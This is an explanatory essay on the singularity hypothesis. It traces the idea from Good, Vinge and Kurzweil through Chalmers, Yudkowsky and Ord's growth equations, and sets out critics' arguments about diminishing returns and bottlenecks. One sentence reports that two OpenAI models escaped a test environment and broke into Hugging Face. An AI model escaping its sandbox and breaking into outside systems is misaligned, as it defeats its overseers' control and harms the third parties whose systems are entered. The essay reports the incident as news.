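# Why AI researchers dispute the singularity hypothesis, and how belief in it shapes the industry

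## What is the singularity hypothesis, and what exactly is disputed?

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will cause a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability, until machines far surpass people and the course of human history changes sharply. The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965. For decades afterwards, it was discussed mostly in science fiction, futurism and a small philosophical literature. It has since spread to the AI industry. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) reported that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event.

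Well-known defenders of the hypothesis include the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some critics think it is plainly false. One of them, the philosopher Thorstad (2024), divides it into three parts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*: a quantity (the general intelligence of machines), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will end in a break in human history. People on both sides often affirm or deny one part and assume they have settled the others.

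### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and the thought was not wholly new. The timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, has Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good himself sketching the explosion in 1959. The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in four steps:

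1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

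The first three steps are close to true by definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate question. Good thought someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The fourth step is the weak one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better still, the next gain is 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about how much each improvement helps with the next. Chalmers later supplied one, the "proportionality thesis" that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The AI theorist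 Yudkowsky (2013) quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a statement of the open problem.

Present-day versions also start with a less capable machine than Good's did. It only has to be skilled enough at AI research, not better than people at everything.

### How the idea changed

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence. He counted AI as one of four routes to it, along with computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge emphasized the limit on foresight, describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be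 discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that exponential trends in information technology would drive the singularity and lead people to merge with their machines. He expected human-level machine intelligence by the end of the 2020s but called that "just the precursor". He dated the singularity itself to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he wrote that growth would look vertical but stay mathematically finite. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions the date, saying it is unclear why the events he predicted for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption.

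In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating three schools of thought about the singularity. Kurzweil's school holds that technological change feeds on itself and accelerates. Vinge's holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future strange, and Good's holds that intelligence can improve intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that these moderate claims support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Nobody can predict what will happen by 2099 by extending a smooth curve if the future after superhuman AI is unpredictable, or if progress departs from that curve. In 2013 he added that Good's intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up, which people had also begun to call a singularity.

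### Terms that slide into one another

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better successors, which are themselves better at building successors. It can happen at any speed. An intelligence explosion is RSI that accelerates, so that capability rises far faster than under human research. The singularity loosely refers to the period of transformation that an intelligence explosion would bring. The word also has a stricter mathematical sense, growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and some models of an intelligence explosion take that form.

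Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, though companies and researchers define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system might reach either level through recursive self-improvement (RSI) or through ordinary human research, so a company could build AGI without an intelligence explosion.

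"Self-improvement" can have a modest or an ambitious meaning. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study bounded forms, in which a model might revise its own output or train on data it has generated, while a fixed outside check decides what counts as better. They reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement (RSI) for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. A model described in a headline as improving itself may therefore be correcting errors in its own code.

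The meaning of "singularity" shifts the most. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presented the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as AI that surpasses humans, and quoted an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who took the word to imply both a loss of control and an AI that sets its own goals.

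In December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although five months earlier he had said we had already entered it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, this time defined the term as a turning point after which AI transcends human control and comprehension. In the same interview, Altman described "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a button that nobody had yet pushed.

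Thorstad disputes a much stronger claim than Altman makes. It holds that machines will become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than the average human, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. He cites two advocates whose minimum is a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and Chalmers, who considers a machine as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Thorstad also raises the fair question of what a multiple of intelligence would measure. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) says that "the takeoff has started", but it also expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Evidence that AI already does much of the work of building AI would therefore support Altman's claim but barely weaken Thorstad's argument, and a proof that thousandfold intelligence is impossible would not refute Altman.

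### How companies make a frontier model

Most current versions of the hypothesis begin with AI taking over AI research, so the dispute depends on what that work consists of.

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that a training program adjusts using data. Development starts when a researcher suspects that a change to the network's design, the data or the training method would give a better model for the same amount of computing. An engineer turns the idea into code, and the team runs experiments, usually on small models because a full-size test would tie up too many chips for too long. Many ideas fail, and some that work on a small model don't work on a large one.

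The company combines the surviving ideas in a full training run, which can use a very large number of chips for weeks or months. The network first learns to predict text, then practises tasks such as programming and receives a score for its attempts. Staff test the result and use what they learn to develop the next round of ideas. All of this requires chips, which a few specialised firms design and manufacture, and data centres with enough electricity to run them.

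AI cannot speed up all these steps equally. More or faster AI workers can produce more ideas and code, since both are mental work. Experiments also need chip time, so a thousand AI researchers sharing one pool of chips will spend much of their time waiting, unless they find experiments that need less computing or choose better ones. A training run can go only as fast as the hardware allows until someone invents a more efficient method, and new chip factories take years to build.

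Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* turns these differences into three feedback loops: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. AI will probably take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory. This explains the interest in a software-only explosion, in which better algorithms drive the process while the stock of chips stays fixed. If better software isn't enough, better chips or more of them could still produce an explosion, but more slowly.

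Research also divides into carrying out experiments and deciding which ones to run. Chen and colleagues discuss an essay in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that current systems are far along in execution while people still choose which problems matter. The ability to choose problems is part of what researchers call research taste. It is hard to train because a test can show whether a program runs, but no comparable test shows whether a question was worth asking. Chen and colleagues also caution that outsiders can observe the most advanced work only through what the companies publish.

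### Six claims in one

The hypothesis, as people now argue about it, contains at least six claims:

1. AI systems will do most of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.
2. AI progress will speed up as a result.
3. The speed-up will sustain itself, because each better system brings the next one sooner.
4. The process will go on long enough to produce superintelligence.
5. The world outside the laboratory will change radically soon afterwards.
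6. All of this is near, meaning years away and not many decades.

A person can accept the first two and reject the rest without contradiction. For example, a researcher might expect AI to take over coding and experiments by 2028 and so triple the pace of progress. She might also expect each further improvement to be harder to find, by about as much as better AI helps with the search. The pace would then triple once and stay there. Ten years' worth of progress would arrive in a little over three, which is a very large change but not an explosion. She might doubt that even this pace would lead to superintelligence at any date worth planning for.

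Someone can also accept some of the later claims and reject others. Progress at a steady tripled pace might still lead to superintelligence eventually, so a person can reject claim 3 and accept claim 4. If superintelligence arrives, clinical trials, factories and building permits might still delay its effects. Sanders reports that Altman himself admits experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data is limited. Radical change could also come without superintelligence. Yudkowsky describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do skilled work and the world economy doubles within months, although the model includes no mind smarter than any existing person.

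The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lays out the full set of claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* and calls it the "superintelligence perspective". Its adherents believe that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and that the resulting feedback loop will dramatically speed up progress. They expect this to quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. They also expect these systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, rather than over decades as electricity and the internet did.

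Williams begins all three beliefs with the word "imminent", so they all include claim 6. His first belief also combines claims 1, 2 and 3, which makes evidence easy to misread. He cites a November 2026 assessment in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at nearly twice their previous rate, probably mostly because of AI. That is evidence for claim 2, but a single doubling of the pace does not show that it will lead to another.

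Williams leans towards the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change, not on the direction in which AI is heading. In his view, they show at most that RSI will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than enthusiasts expect.

Many of the earlier critics Thorstad lists doubted that general intelligence was a coherent idea, or that machines would reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad sets both doubts aside for the sake of argument and disputes the assumptions about growth. Other critics dispute several claims at once. The writer Ramez Naam, in Smith's summary, holds that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process (claim 1), that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating (claim 2), and that diminishing returns will shrink the help that each better system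 gives (claim 3). Better AI and more data could overturn the first two objections within a year or so, but the third would still apply to a fully automated laboratory because it concerns how hard new ideas are to find.

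## Why would AI that improves AI cause an explosion rather than steady progress?

Good's argument lacked the premise that each improvement in a machine helps enough with the next one. Philosophers and AI theorists first defended this premise with general reasoning about minds and evolution. Economists have since turned it into an equation whose terms researchers can try to measure.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

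*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the most careful philosophical version of the argument. Chalmers argued that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person, that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this in turn will lead to superintelligence. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to hold back, stops people or machines from using their abilities. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

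Chalmers supported the first step partly by arguing that the brain is a physical machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster.

The second step depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same limit, since improving the simulation only makes it match the original brain more closely. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The industry took this route, so the second step looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

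The third step depends on the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's version of Good's missing premise. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the person who designed the first. Chalmers only needed the thesis to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

David Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and he had two replies. First, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, yet he helped to invent the computer. Second, even if intelligence rose only a little, machines that thought much faster than people would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

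The Turing example supports the thesis less than it seems to. It suggests that a modest advantage can matter a great deal at one point on the scale, but the thesis requires that the advantage keep mattering at every later point, after the easier inventions have been made. The reply about speed is stronger because it does not depend on any claim about intelligence.

Chalmers also saw that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. The same series of machines can show steady percentage gains on one scale and shrinking ones on another. In chess, for example, programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Chalmers avoided this problem by replacing general intelligence with any ability that helps to build systems with more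 of that ability, such as programming. Such an ability could explode by itself. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would rise with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to investment. An AI uses its thinking to improve its own hardware or algorithms, which gives it more or better thinking to reinvest. He asked how large the return is, and illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

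In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each round, k, determines whether the process grows, but the length of each round strongly affects how fast it grows.

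Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in the same terms:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further step in ability takes exponentially more computing, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon stops getting anywhere.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. This is roughly how human civilisation has grown, as people reinvested their discoveries in making more of them.
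- With k well above 1 and short delays, there is an intelligence explosion.

He expected the third, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. If improving a brain became drastically harder at each stage, evolution should have taken perhaps ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The fossil record shows no such slowdown. Natural selection, which works by blind trial and error, kept producing improvements at a fairly steady rate. A designer that became more capable with each improvement should therefore improve faster and faster. People haven't been able to do this because they couldn't use the gains from agriculture or science to enlarge the human brain or speed up its neurons.

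He also thought an AI would favour quick investments over large ones. An investment that returns a tenth of a percent every hour, continually reinvested, grows more than six-thousandfold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in the same year. An AI would therefore improve its software and rent more computers long before it built a chip factory.

The evolutionary argument is good evidence against a sudden jump in difficulty just above the human level, but much weaker evidence about the rate of return in AI research. Yudkowsky admitted that the fossil record is hard to quantify, and that difficulty almost certainly follows different curves for evolution and for engineers. He asked for explicit return-on-investment curves that people could check against history.

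### A model of software that improves itself

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) traces several recent models back to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which research produces new ideas but ideas become harder to find. To apply the theory to AI, modellers need something to measure, and they have often chosen software efficiency over intelligence. Software is twice as efficient if the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality.

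The simplest version has one equation:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here the growth rate is a percentage rate, such as 10% a month. The symbols mean the following:

- S is the efficiency of AI software.
- R is the amount of research effort at a given moment.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
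- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more each gain in S slows down the next.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R rises in step with S. Putting S in place of R, and letting c absorb the number of chips, gives:

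growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if it is smaller, the growth rate falls. Modellers usually state this as a ratio, the returns to research, r = λ/β. It gives the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1 the loop accelerates, and below 1 it slows. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is 1 for both.)

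Suppose that λ is 1, that AI has just taken over the research, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.8, each doubling requires about 1.74 times as much research as the one before (2 to the power 0.8). But the research workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes only 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 1.25, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, even with twice the workforce.

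| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months | Heads to infinity near month 46 |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | Continues at the same percentage rate |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 19% longer | 29 months | 148 months | Continues ever more slowly |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes under three years in the first case and over twelve in the last, although both start at the same speed and their values of r look fairly similar.

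Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. With β at 0.8 and a fixed number of human researchers, the tenth doubling alone would take more than seventy years. The loop accelerates anyway because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. To refute the hypothesis by citing diminishing returns, a critic therefore has to show that they are steep enough to push r below 1.

The model assumes that AI does all the research and puts λ at the top of its plausible range, and both assumptions favour an explosion. If β stays at 0.8 but λ falls to 0.7, r drops to 0.875 and the loop slows down. The equation also leaves out the computing that experiments need. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered that need and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and concluded that a runaway loop was possible despite both. Their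 summary of the paper adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so these obstacles might shrink as the software improves.

Ord observes that a model of this kind describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely an explosion in the supply of AI labour. It would end with a vast number of AI researchers, each no more intelligent than those at the start. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since these researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent. However, unlimited computing power would not necessarily make up for abilities that current training fails to produce. Much recent progress has come from tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance might level off on tasks where no such check exists.

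### What researchers have measured

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth in research effort in a field of AI with the fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If cumulative effort doubled four times while efficiency doubled five times, r would be 1.25.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate returns for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from trial and error. A large share of the probability lies above 1, where returns compound, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. They conclude that a software-only explosion is hard to rule out, but spend much of the article explaining why the estimates are poor. Nobody has good measures of either the effort put in or the resulting progress.

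A modest error can change the answer. If cumulative effort actually went through 25% more doublings than recorded, an estimate of 1.25 falls to exactly 1. Effort is especially hard to measure because it includes the number of researchers, their skill and the computing they use. Computing grew along with the workforce in most of the historical record, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional computing.

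Even an accurate estimate of r would describe only the past. Ord shows that nobody can use returns over a limited stretch to confirm or rule out unlimited acceleration unless they already know the shape of the whole curve. The value of r could fall as the easier improvements run out. If it stayed at 1.25 for the first five doublings in the worked example and then dropped below 1, the acceleration would end after 23 months, but by then the software would be 32 times as efficient.

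The size of an explosion is therefore a separate question from whether one begins. Davidson, one of the best-known defenders of the software-only explosion, considers a very large one unlikely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he guesses that a software-only explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. He puts the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at only about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from computing and software combined, although in his scenario software alone would have to supply it. These estimates are judgments informed by a model, and they rest on the same weak data.

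### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

In the first row of the table, efficiency passes every finite level before month 46, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. He suggests treating infinities in these models as physicists do, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over. More importantly, he argues that infinite growth is harder to get than the equation implies, even in theory.

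In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If S increases at a rate proportional to S × log S, its percentage growth rate keeps rising and it eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it is still finite on every date. Data can also look like the approach to a singularity when no singularity is coming. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity.

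Among equations of this type, growth that accelerates without diverging is a narrow special case. It becomes the normal case once the equation includes the fact that improvement comes in rounds, since a new model must be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. The equation above leaves this out, so each tiny gain helps with the next immediately. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

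He proves that when progress comes in rounds, capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold together:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added up forever, come to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added up forever, have no upper limit.

The first condition is the harder one to meet, because the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If they take a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and keep halving, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If they take a year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they shrink too slowly, and the total time grows without limit. Even a very large gain per round can't make up for that. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the same fixed gain each time is enough for an explosion.

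The researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The next doubling takes two years. The one after that takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

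With a minimum round length, growth in the worked example keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. Suppose r is still 1.25, but each round takes three months and its gain depends on the software available at the start of the round. At month 46, when the original version reaches infinity, the software is about 800 times as efficient as it was at the beginning. It passes 1,000 times by month 48, compared with month 35 in the original version.

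Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and developing a better way to train models could take months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools contribute so little to the model's research ability that the gains would probably run out quickly, and further progress would then depend on slower kinds of improvement.

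He describes a plausible course for an explosion under these limits. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, which makes this the only phase of faster-than-exponential growth. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth may settle into a new, much steeper exponential. Eventually capability levels off near some ceiling.

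Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar limit with a different model. His version of Yudkowsky's k is the boost that better AI gives to later research, after losses in testing, review and integration, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More people or chips can speed up this growth only so far. If the ratio is 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half in each cycle, and companies must shorten the cycle to go faster.

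Burtsev's model also implies that a steeper line on a chart of AI capability is weak evidence of whether the ratio has passed 1. A company with a ratio below 1 can make very rapid progress by spending more on staff and computing. A company whose ratio has just passed 1 may look no different from before, because the extra growth is small at first. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much each generation of AI helped to produce the next, and how much harder the work had become.

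The process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord says that even a constant tenfold speed-up of research would bring many of the dangers people associate with an explosion. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, because these strongly affect what happens next.

### Adding chips and money to the loop

So far the stock of chips has stayed fixed, but AI could also help to improve chips or to pay for more of them.

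In the simple model, the software and chip loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose software has an r of 0.8, and AI also does the research on chips, where doubling cumulative effort yields only 0.3 doublings in the computing that a given budget buys. The amount of AI research a company can run depends on its software efficiency multiplied by its computing, so doubling cumulative effort in both fields brings 0.8 doublings from software and 0.3 from chips. The total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

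*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), an April working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, develops a general version of this idea. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes faster than exponential if the combined strength of the two loops outweighs diminishing returns.

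They ran a simple simulation with numbers based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. It still did so with bottlenecks, as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

The 5% is the most striking part because the rest of the economy's research would barely have to change. The software condition is far more demanding, since automating all of it is much harder than automating most of it, and the six years do not include the time needed to get there. The six-year figure also depends on how well past trends describe a world in which AI does the research. And if Ord is right about generation times, some limit outside the equations would have to take effect by the projected date, so the date is not a forecast of infinite output.

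Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are lowest for software, the fastest loop, and highest for chip production, the slowest.

Economic growth may depend even more on the slow loops. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of advanced AI found that automating all production would by itself greatly raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone.

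A loop can also run through several companies. In Burtsev's model, every company can have a ratio below 1 while the industry's ratio is above 1, because one company's discoveries make researchers at the others more productive, and some of their discoveries then help the first company. Publishing results, hiring from competitors and using the same AI tools all strengthen this effect. A company that looked only at its own research could therefore fail to see that the industry's progress was self-sustaining.

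## Why do critics expect the process to slow down?

The equation in the previous section produces an explosion whenever research effort grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Critics doubt that this would last. Thorstad gives five reasons: the strength of the claim, ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks, physical limits, and intelligence rising more slowly than the computing power behind it.

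### The strength of the claim

Thorstad begins with how much growth the hypothesis requires. If machine intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume faster growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong should start with a low probability, and that to raise it, advocates need a lot of good evidence beyond showing that such growth is physically possible.

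He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 had it reaching infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, replied that growth of this kind has a precedent. Some analyses find that economic growth has followed a hyperbolic curve over the very long run, so a further acceleration would continue an old pattern. This is a fair reason to start from a higher probability, but population growth also looked hyperbolic before it stopped following that curve.

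Another commenter asked why the acceleration must last at all, since a few days of it might be enough. A defender of the paper replied that a short acceleration produces something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the break comes when people stop being the smartest agents in the world, however long the growth continues afterwards. The two sides disagree about how much growth the hypothesis needs, as well as how much is likely.

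### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, not from who works on it.

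The usual reply is that the research workforce could grow even faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad's own chip figures help show how. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had also doubled each time, progress would have sped up enormously. The workforce grew more slowly because chip companies had to find and pay people. An AI that does its own research would not have that problem, although ideas for better AI software may get harder to find much faster than ideas for better chips did.

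Thorstad grants that many of the models behind the hypothesis already include diminishing returns, but he argues that even a small rate of decline adds up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. The decline might not matter for a modest step beyond current knowledge, but it would matter for growth of many orders of magnitude. This argument is incomplete because the workforce also compounds over those rounds. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for evidence that the workforce would outpace the decline throughout, because past data cover only the early stages.

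His criticism of Bostrom is also strong. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated the speed of progress by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant and design effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only exponential. Bostrom got his eighteen-month singularity by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supported this by supposing that computers had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort, but the eighteenfold increase in chip research contradicts that.

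### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A process can speed up only as much as its slowest parts allow. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, imagines an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the rest. Even if they made that part instant, the algorithm would run at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

For example, suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and writing code and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI did the 90 days of work instantly, the project would still take 10 days. If AI did that work ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, making it only about five times faster overall. To make the project a hundred times faster, AI would have to eliminate 99 of the 100 days.

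The same arithmetic applies to improvements inside an AI system. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, reducing one's use to almost nothing only halves the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts it is good at and progress then stalls on the others.

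Amdahl's limit rises if the slow part takes less time. If better planning cut the 10 days of experiments to 5, the maximum speed-up would double to twentyfold. The limit would also rise if less of the work needed people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient AI, which supplies more labour for tasks machines can already do, from more capable AI, which also reduces the share of tasks only people can do. A human bottleneck could therefore disappear as models improve. The paper leaves out the computing needed for experiments, the bottleneck critics stress most.

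### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Even if AI supplies unlimited thinking, a critic of the software-only explosion can still expect progress to hit a limit, because experiments need chips.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed recipe for research, but researchers can adapt. When chips are scarce, they can choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, or stop unpromising ones early. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Below 1, a fixed supply of one input eventually caps output, however much of the other is available. At 1 or above, there is no cap.

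Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson answers the objection, uses a standard formula. With equal weights on thinking (T) and experiments (E), it is:

speed of progress = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × T^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/elasticity. Suppose E and T both start at 1, so that the speed is also 1, and then T grows without limit while E stays fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so the T term shrinks toward zero and the speed approaches a maximum of (½)^(1/ρ). That maximum is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 16 at an elasticity of 0.8 (ρ = −0.25).

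| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the thinking | Speed with 1,000 times | Speed with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
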